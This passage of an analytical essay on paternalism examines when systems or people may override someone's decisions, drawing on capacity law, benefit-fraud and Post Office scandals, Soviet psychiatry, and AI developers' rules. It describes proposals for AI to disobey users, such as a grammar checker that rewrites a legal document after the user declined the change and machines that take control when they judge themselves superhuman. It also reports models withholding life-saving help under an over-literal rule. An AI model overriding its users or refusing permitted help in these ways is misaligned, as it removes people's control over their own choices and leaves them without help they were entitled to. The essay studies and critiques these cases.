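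Opponents in Congress want to end the mandate. The House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to defund it. Then, in April and May, Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, proposed repealing it. The act doesn't require any remote control, although some opponents call the technology a government "kill switch". MADD says it would reject a system that gave the police or the government access. Massie's objection still applies, because a car can wrongly stop someone without any official being involved.

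### Who had to prove what

| | MiDAS | Horizon | Driver-impairment technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Conflicting wage records, then an unanswered questionnaire | Less cash or stock than Horizon calculated | Alcohol in breath or skin, eye movements or steering |
| Defect inferred | Intent to defraud | Theft, false accounting or carelessness | Impairment |
| Action | Repayment, penalties, seized wages and tax refunds | Repayment, dismissal, prosecution | The car won't start, or limits driving |
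| Who could reverse it | The agency, or a judge on appeal | The Post Office or the courts, and finally Parliament | Undecided |
| Time to reverse it | Up to four years for the agency's review | More than ten years in many cases | Minutes, if it is to help the driver |

Fraud requires intent, so Michigan should have had to show that a claimant meant to deceive. MiDAS put the burden on claimants instead, giving them ten days to explain themselves and treating silence as guilt. Sub-postmasters had the much stronger protection of a criminal trial, in which the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. But the Court of Appeal concluded in 2021 that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", because it treated the shortfall Horizon showed as a certain loss and left the accused to prove otherwise.

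In both places, the burden fell on the people with the least access to the evidence. A claimant could at least find old payslips if she knew she needed them, but an operator had no way to inspect Fujitsu's error logs.

A sober driver whose car refused to start would be in a similar position, since she couldn't contest the sensor's reading. But federal law requires proof about the technology before it reaches her, because a safety standard must be practicable and include an objective test. NHTSA is developing a device that imitates a drunk person's breath so that it can check sensors repeatedly. If Michigan had run MiDAS on a few hundred old claims with known outcomes, it would probably have noticed the problem with averaged wages before accusing anyone.

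Demanding this proof also causes delay, and drunk drivers kill people in the meantime. Abbas Taylor told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, she hears that "more people need to die before we're willing to fix this".

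## What ethics, law and developers' rules require before an override

No instrument can measure whether a patient is able to decide about a blood thinner the way a breath sensor can measure whether a driver has drunk too much. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out a legal test for this in England and Wales. Doctors and judges have applied it to refusals for almost twenty years, and it is the best-developed method for distinguishing disagreement from incapacity.

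### The capacity test, step by step

Suppose PE-TER has recorded the patient's refusal as impaired judgement, and the hospital wants to give him the drug anyway. The Act presumes that he has the capacity to decide, so anyone who claims he lacks it must show that this is more likely than not.

The hospital would then have to specify the decision, which here is whether to take a full dose today. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the facts of the case determine which information is relevant to a decision. The patient would have to understand that untreated clots can kill, that very small ones may not need treatment, and that the drug makes another bleed more likely. He wouldn't have to understand how PE-TER ranks treatments.

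The hospital must also take all practicable steps to help him decide. A nurse could explain the risks in plain language, or wait until he is less breathless if the delay is safe.

The next step is the functional test of capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can't make a decision if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate their choice. But retaining the information for a short time can be enough, and they may communicate by any means.

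Weighing is the hardest of these to assess. A patient who says "I know the clot might kill me, but I'd rather risk that than bleed again" has weighed the information. He may give a fact no weight, as long as he is able to take it into account. A patient who repeats the death rate correctly but insists that the scan belongs to someone else may be unable to weigh his own risk.

Finally, the inability must be "because of" an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The hospital can establish this link if the patient can't keep both risks in mind because low oxygen has made him delirious, but not if he can't think because his son is shouting at him to refuse.

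The Supreme Court requires judges to ask first whether a person is unable to make the decision, and then what causes the inability. An assessor who starts with a diagnosis of dementia may interpret every odd answer as a symptom. *Assessing a person's capacity to engage in sexual relations*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, points out that the Mental Capacity Act's own Code of Practice starts with the diagnosis. Even specialist judges can apply the wrong test. Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations should be based on a clear causative nexus* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal found that the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases, had done so.

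PE-TER's record would satisfy none of these steps. It contains a refusal and a conclusion, but no conversation with the patient, no evidence of what he can't do and no cause for any inability.

### Why even an irrational refusal can stand

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids treating someone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The government's explanatory notes add that a person with capacity has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". Under English law, therefore, a refusal alone doesn't show that a patient is irrational, and an irrational patient keeps the right to refuse unless his irrationality amounts to incapacity. According to the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a capable adult's decision about treatment "does not have to be justified to anyone", and treating him without consent is a criminal assault, however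 good the intention.

A finding of incapacity doesn't automatically authorise the treatment. The person deciding for the patient must act in his best interests, which includes considering his wishes, his values and whether he is likely to regain capacity. The decision-maker must also consider whether a less restrictive option would be as effective. Staff may restrain the patient only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

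Mr B's case shows how much a person's wishes can count. He was a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness who refused to let surgeons amputate his infected foot. The judge found that he lacked capacity and would probably die without the operation, but refused to authorise it because forcing it on him would not have been in his best interests.

### A refusal of dialysis

A November 2015 case closely resembles the refusal of the blood thinner. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, MacDonald (2015) had to decide whether a woman known as C could refuse dialysis. She had damaged her kidneys by taking 60 paracetamol tablets in a suicide attempt. One of her doctors put her kidneys' chance of recovery at 85–95%. Without dialysis, she was likely to die within five to ten days.

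Two psychiatrists concluded that C couldn't weigh her good prognosis. One described her thinking as rigid and her decision as "unexplained and seemingly irrational". The other said she couldn't consider alternative futures or put herself in her daughters' place. Both linked this to a personality disorder, but were cautious about whether the disorder or just her character explained her refusal. A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity, but the judge found serious shortcomings in his report.

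MacDonald decided that, on balance, C had capacity, and dismissed the hospital's application to treat her. She died later that month.

C had always lived for looks, money and what she called a life that "sparkles". After breast cancer, a broken relationship and the loss of her home, she told the third psychiatrist that she knew she could get better but didn't want to. This suggests different values rather than an inability to weigh the facts. Her pessimism also had some basis, because she was already almost nine weeks past the overdose and her doctors expected recovery to become unlikely after three months.

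MacDonald quotes an earlier judge's warning that everyone who helps a vulnerable adult, including the judge, may feel drawn towards the more protective outcome and so assess capacity less objectively. A system that ranks treatments by survival has a similar bias, because it would score C's refusal of dialysis as a mistake whatever she valued.

### How clinicians use the test

C's doctors disagreed about her capacity. Before the overdose, she had refused a cancer drug because "it made her fat", and nobody appears to have questioned her capacity then. The doctors began to question it when she refused treatment that would keep her alive.

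Studies of hospital referrals suggest that doctors often request a capacity assessment when a patient refuses treatment or tries to leave. Doctors scrutinise consent less, although a confused patient can consent as easily as refuse. In a 2011 review of published studies, Laura Sessums and colleagues found that about 26% of patients on medical wards lacked capacity, and that clinicians recognised only 42% of these patients. Their figures imply that for every 100 patients, clinicians would correctly identify 11 who lack capacity, miss 15, and wrongly judge that about 4 others lack it.

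A hospital that assesses decision-making capacity only when patients refuse treatment will miss most of the patients who lack it. Suppose 26 in 100 patients lack capacity, 10 in 100 refuse treatment, and the two are unrelated. Assessing everyone who refuses would identify only about 3 of the 26, and the rest would be treated without valid consent. An AI system that checks capacity only after a disagreement would likewise miss people who lack capacity but agree, and its records would make incapacity appear to occur only among people who disagree.

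A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Mental Capacity Act in 2014 found that people involved in care widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity and sometimes used it to justify leaving vulnerable adults at risk. A chatbot makes a similar mistake if it accepts a suicidal user's refusal of help without asking anything further.

Some critics want to abolish capacity tests. In 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued that these tests discriminate against disabled people and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. It wants states to help people make decisions instead of deciding for them and, where someone's wishes remain unclear, to follow the best interpretation of those wishes. This would remove the finding of incapacity that permits an override. It's less clear how the committee's approach would help a delirious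 man who keeps pulling out his oxygen tube and whose earlier wishes nobody knows.

### A diagnosis that absorbed dissent

Soviet psychiatry shows the danger of counting a disputed opinion as a symptom. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the authorities confined many political dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. A frequent diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", a concept associated with the Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky. The supposed illness developed so slowly that a patient might never hallucinate and seem normal to family and colleagues. Its signs could include stubbornness, conflict with authority and "delusions of reform".

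The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya joined a 1968 protest in Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Psychiatrists later gave her this diagnosis, and the authorities held her in psychiatric custody until 1972. If wanting political reform is a symptom, a dissident confirms the diagnosis by defending her views, and doctors can record her claim to be well as a lack of insight. Holding a job isn't evidence against the diagnosis either, because the illness is supposed to be mild, so she would seem to have recovered only if she gave up her views.

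Some of the psychiatrists may have believed in the diagnosis, since Soviet psychiatrists defined schizophrenia more broadly than most foreign psychiatrists did. But a sincere doctor can still apply a circular test. Independent assessments were the main check. The dissident general Petro Grigorenko spent years in Soviet psychiatric detention before reaching the United States, where American psychiatrists examined him in 1979 and found no mental illness.

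The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* would better protect someone like Gorbanevskaya, because an assessor would have to identify something she couldn't do, such as understand that protesting might lead to her arrest. But a hostile assessor could still claim that she couldn't "weigh" the benefits of obeying. A chatbot company that lists distrust of chatbots as a sign of delusion would be repeating the Soviet error of treating disagreement as mental illness, even if it had no political motive.

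### Overriding people for their own good

The case for soft paternalism depends on whether a choice is really the person's own. According to Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that preventing self-harm is a good reason for a criminal prohibition only when the conduct is "less than substantially voluntary". If a delirious patient pulls out a drip that he would want when lucid, stopping him protects his own aims.

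It is hard to say when a choice counts as involuntary. The patient with the lung clot is frightened of another bleed, and fear affects most serious medical choices. If any strong emotion made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would allow almost everything that hard paternalism does. Feinberg avoids this by requiring that the choice be "substantially" involuntary, but somebody still has to decide which choices meet that standard.

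A strict line between people who may be overridden and people who may not has odd results wherever it falls. Two patients may differ only slightly in how well they understand a drug, yet a doctor may force it on one and not the other. A complete ban on hard paternalism would also forbid a tiny interference that saves a competent person from a terrible loss. Defenders of a firm line can answer that doctors need a rule they can apply, and that people with power over others tend to overestimate how much good interfering will do.

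### Whether higher stakes demand more capacity

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a patient may need more decision-making ability to refuse a treatment than to accept it, because riskier choices require more ability. If honoring the choice of someone who lacks that ability would be fatal, they thought it reasonable to accept a greater risk of overriding someone who has it.

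Opponents find it absurd that a patient could be competent to accept the blood thinner but not to refuse it, because a person whose only valid answer is yes doesn't have a choice. A compromise is to require the same ability whatever the stakes, but check it more carefully when they are higher, for example with a second assessor.

English law is close to this compromise. In *A Local Authority v JB*, the Supreme Court cited the Code of Practice's guidance that when a decision could have grave consequences, it is "even more important" that the person understands the relevant information. But the court also held that a person whose capacity is in doubt shouldn't have to foresee more consequences, or analyse them in more detail, than people with full capacity do. The standard of proof is still more likely than not, even when the patient may die.

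A sliding scale would be especially risky in an automated system. Suppose PE-TER puts the risk of death from this clot at 30% and the true figure is 2%. The inflated figure would raise the standard the patient has to meet, even though the danger of the clot is part of what he disputes. This would violate the independence principle, so a different source would have to estimate the stakes.

### Whether an accurate judgement makes an override right

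Philosophers also disagree about why paternalism is wrong when it is. Jonathan Quong thinks that its core is a negative judgement about someone's ability to pursue their own interests. *Paternalism at a Distance* objects, as other writers do, that if there is good evidence for the judgement, it's hard to see how acting on it could be wrong merely because it is negative.

LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises a new account by the philosopher Jonathan Parry that avoids this problem. Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. On his view, it is a trespass to benefit a competent person without adequately consulting her will, just as it would be for a neighbour to repaint her house without asking, even if it looked better afterwards.

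Quong finds an override troubling because of the label it implies, but Parry holds that it would wrong a competent patient even if PE-TER said nothing about his mind and the drug saved his life. On this view, a correct estimate of the patient's error rate, which decided the matter in the off-switch game, would not give PE-TER permission to override him. Parry's account gives this right only to competent people, so it doesn't protect a delirious patient in the same way and still needs something like the capacity test. It also doesn't settle how much consultation is adequate.

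### Paternalism by software

Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism refers to what the person interfering believes, and software may not believe anything. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the definition needs only small changes, because an AI health app pursues a goal, acts as if it had an idea of what is good for the user, and steers her towards it. He thinks this makes the app itself paternalistic, not only its designers.

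Kühler argues that a user who installs an app doesn't thereby consent to everything it does. In his example, an app detects a probable food intolerance that the user doesn't know about and leaves the ingredient responsible out of every recipe it suggests. The app may be right about the intolerance, but she can't consent to an exclusion she has never heard of. A sentence explaining the omission would solve much of the problem.

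Another disagreement is about whether AI systems should adapt to each patient's values. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall recommends building systems that can, so that a patient could rank quality of life above survival. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* considers this unnecessary if doctors understand what a system is designed to achieve, explain it and ask patients what matters to them. Relying on doctors would be cheaper, but it requires them to have time for the conversation and doesn't help someone who uses a health app alone.

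Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 participants about 23 everyday situations involving AI assistants. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, including some that they didn't see as reducing their autonomy. So designers can't assume that people will accept an action just because they don't see it as reducing their autonomy. General acceptance also doesn't count as consent from a particular user.

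### Protecting other people

The patient's refusal of a blood thinner mainly endangers him. If he had an infectious disease and refused to stay away from other patients, a hospital could isolate him under public health law without claiming that he was irrational. The justification would be the danger to people who hadn't agreed to the risk, as it is for stopping a drunk driver. The hospital would still need evidence of the danger, and its response would have to be proportionate.

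Capacity law doesn't always separate protecting the person from protecting others. JB wanted sexual relationships with women, and the question was whether capacity to make that decision required him to understand that the other person must consent. The Supreme Court held that it did, because the foreseeable consequences of a decision include harm to others, and a person must be able to understand those consequences. It rejected his lawyer's argument that the Mental Capacity Act exists to protect the person whose capacity is in doubt, and that protecting the public is a matter for criminal law.

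The ruling makes sense for this decision, because nobody can properly decide to have sex with someone while ignoring whether she consents. But the more capacity tests are used to protect the public, the more tempting it becomes to call a dangerous person incapable. A separate English law, the Mental Health Act 1983, sometimes allows doctors to detain people and treat them for a mental disorder even if they have capacity, for their own health or safety or to protect others. People therefore have a weaker right to refuse psychiatric treatment than to refuse a blood thinner.

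A chatbot company should also keep concerns about harm to others separate from judgments about a user's rationality. If it refuses to help someone plan an attack, it can cite the danger to potential victims. Recording the user as delusional doesn't strengthen that reason, and the record may be false.

### Machines that refuse an instruction

Some researchers want machines to disobey when obeying would do harm. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, takes guide dogs as her model. Trainers teach a guide dog to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming. The handler is rational but can't see the car, and the refusal serves her aim of crossing safely.

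Mirsky describes five steps for a machine that does the same. The machine needs to know its standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe. It then works out what the handler wants now, infers how the handler plans to get there, and checks whether that plan conflicts with a standing goal. If it does, the machine can suggest another route, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order.

When a guide dog stops, its handler can still ask someone what is happening. Mirsky gives other examples that go much further. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But an odd phrase in a contract may be deliberate, and the lawyer who dismissed the correction had probably read it. Mirsky also describes machines that would take over temporarily when they judge that they can perform at a superhuman level. Under that rule, an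 overconfident machine would take control most readily when it shouldn't, as the off-switch game showed.

She acknowledges that people may lose trust in a machine that contradicts them, even when it's right, and that responsibility for mistakes becomes harder to establish. An attacker could also exploit a machine's ability to disobey by turning it against its own safeguards. She therefore recommends starting in fully cooperative settings with clear limits, and leaving ultimate control with human designers. That protects people from a runaway machine, but it gives no control to the user, whose order the machine rejects.

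Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give users more power. They consider it meaningless to let a machine refuse unless it can give reasons, and irresponsible never to let people have the last word. Whether a user can overrule the refusal depends on the machine's reason for it:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
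| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger others or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do | In an emergency |

The user would have to show that she has the authority to overrule the machine, and accept liability for the result. If the machine refused on ethical or legal grounds, she would also have to argue her case in a structured dialogue. One example is a robot that won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. Under this scheme the owner could overrule it because the danger is to himself, and a diagnosis of addiction alone wouldn't take away that right.

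The weakest part of the scheme is the row for unethical and illegal acts. Slavkovik and colleagues describe an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because phishing is immoral. The user can overrule the refusal if the machine classifies it as an ethical objection, but not if it classifies the emails as a danger to others. Accepting liability wouldn't help the victims much if the user had no money or disappeared. The scheme would work better if harm to others always took priority over the other categories.

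### European rules on automated systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

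These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The 2028 date would probably apply to a medical system like PE-TER.

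Article 14 would give Dr. Parker, but not the patient, the power to reject PE-TER's recommendation. If PE-TER accepted his refusal and recommended monitoring, Article 14 would even let her reverse that output, and only the law on consent would stop her from giving him the drug. Knowing about automation bias doesn't make someone immune to it, as the trials with AI-trained physicians showed.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises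 automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

The word "solely" limits this right. If a doctor reviews PE-TER's recommendation and makes the decision herself, Article 22 doesn't usually apply. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A hospital that always followed PE-TER's capacity labels might face the same argument. Michigan's agency reversed nearly half of its staff-assisted fraud findings on review, so the law shouldn't treat a brief human check as a sufficient safeguard.

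Contesting a decision also takes time. Back payments can largely correct a wrongly stopped benefit, but nobody can undo an injection that has caused a bleed. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* recommends that protection increase with a system's authority, the potential harm and how hard that harm is to reverse. It allows exceptions in life-threatening emergencies, where explaining everything first could delay treatment. It also warns that a right to refuse AI means little if the hospital has no reasonable alternative to offer.

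### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

No law requires a chatbot to follow the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* when it answers a worried user, so the developer's own rules matter more. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, if a request appears to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover delusion and mania, where a model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis in reality.

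The Model Spec also has a rule on imminent danger, which *SpecEval* reproduces. A model should try to prevent the harm, but "must avoid overstepping or being judgemental about the situation". It should suggest precautions and admit that it lacks professional training. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenagers that put safety ahead of other goals, such as intellectual freedom. These principles depend on a user's age rather than on any inability the user has shown. An age rule is easy to apply, but it will needlessly restrict some mature 17-year-olds and fail to cover some vulnerable adults.

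In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone asks about a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always direct the user to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the company that built the app has told it to stick to other topics.

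The two developers agree on most cases but reach their answers differently. OpenAI gives its models something close to a procedure, which is to raise the concern and then accept the answer. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement, including about whether someone would, on reflection, approve of depending on Claude. That could help Claude notice when a user's requests no longer reflect what she wants. But it also requires Claude to estimate what she would choose on reflection, and Infante and colleagues argued that she may have no settled preference.

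The constitution also distinguishes refusing from taking control. Claude may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it. Most of Mirsky's guide-dog cases would count as refusing, but her grammar checker goes further because it changes the document after the user has said no.

### How well models follow their developers' rules

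*SpecEval* tested whether models follow their own developers' published rules, using 20 generated prompts for each rule and a model from the same developer to judge whether each reply complied. Anthropic's models scored about 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Each developer had different rules, so a higher score may partly reflect rules that are easier to follow. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's rules were its older 2023 constitution, so these figures don't describe current systems. They also cover all kinds of behaviour, not just how models treat a user's decisions.

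The most relevant result concerns the rule on imminent danger. Most models scored badly on it because their replies tended to try to prevent the harm, while the rule asks for a disclaimer and generic advice. In one example, the judges marked replies as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. *SpecEval* calls the rule badly worded and argues that the judges applied it too literally. A developer that trained a model to score well on this rule might end up with one that withholds life-saving instructions to stay within the limits of its expertise.

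### Conditions that recur, and where they conflict

Several conditions for an override appear in more than one of these sets of rules.

| Condition | *Mental Capacity Act 2005* | EU rules (AI Act Article 14, GDPR Article 22) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence of impairment | An inability to decide, with an impairment as its cause | No test of impairment | Signs in the conversation |
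| Proportionality | Less restrictive options considered; restraint must fit the harm | Oversight must match the risk | Raise concerns first; lean towards autonomy when the risk is to oneself |
| Reversibility | Consider whether the person will regain capacity | An overseer can reverse an output or stop the system | No general rule, though users can often go elsewhere |
| Notice | Involve the person as far as practicable | The GDPR requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions | Claude should tell users what it won't help with |
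| Appeal | The Court of Protection | Human review under Article 22 | No formal appeal to a person |

The rules conflict most sharply over a patient who is irrational but has the capacity to decide. English law protects the patient's refusal of medical treatment. Culver and Gert would allow doctors to override some irrational refusals, and a sliding-scale test of capacity would class some of these patients as incapable. A developer that operates worldwide can't satisfy all three, but it could choose the English rule for adults on the ground that a chatbot has much weaker evidence about a person's mind than a psychiatrist who has spent an hour with them.

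The requirements also conflict over whether to explain a refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine to justify every refusal, but under the version of the Model Spec that *SpecEval* tested, most refusals should be an apology of about one sentence. OpenAI wanted to avoid preachy replies, and a long explanation can become one. But a user who gets only an apology can't tell whether the model has misread her request or classed her as unwell. One sentence could be enough if it gave the actual reason.

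Notifying users can also conflict with safety, because telling a paranoid user that software has flagged him for paranoia may frighten him and make him less likely to accept help. This problem has no exact equivalent under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, because an assessor normally has to talk to the person. A company could reduce the problem by explaining its screening to all users in advance, then describing any later switch to a different model neutrally.

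An appeal is most useful when an override lasts for a while and can be undone. For the patient with the lung clot, the checks have to come before the injection. A capable adult's refusal should stop the pump while someone assesses him. If the doctors reasonably believe that he lacks capacity and may die before a court can rule, English law lets them give life-saving treatment in the meantime.
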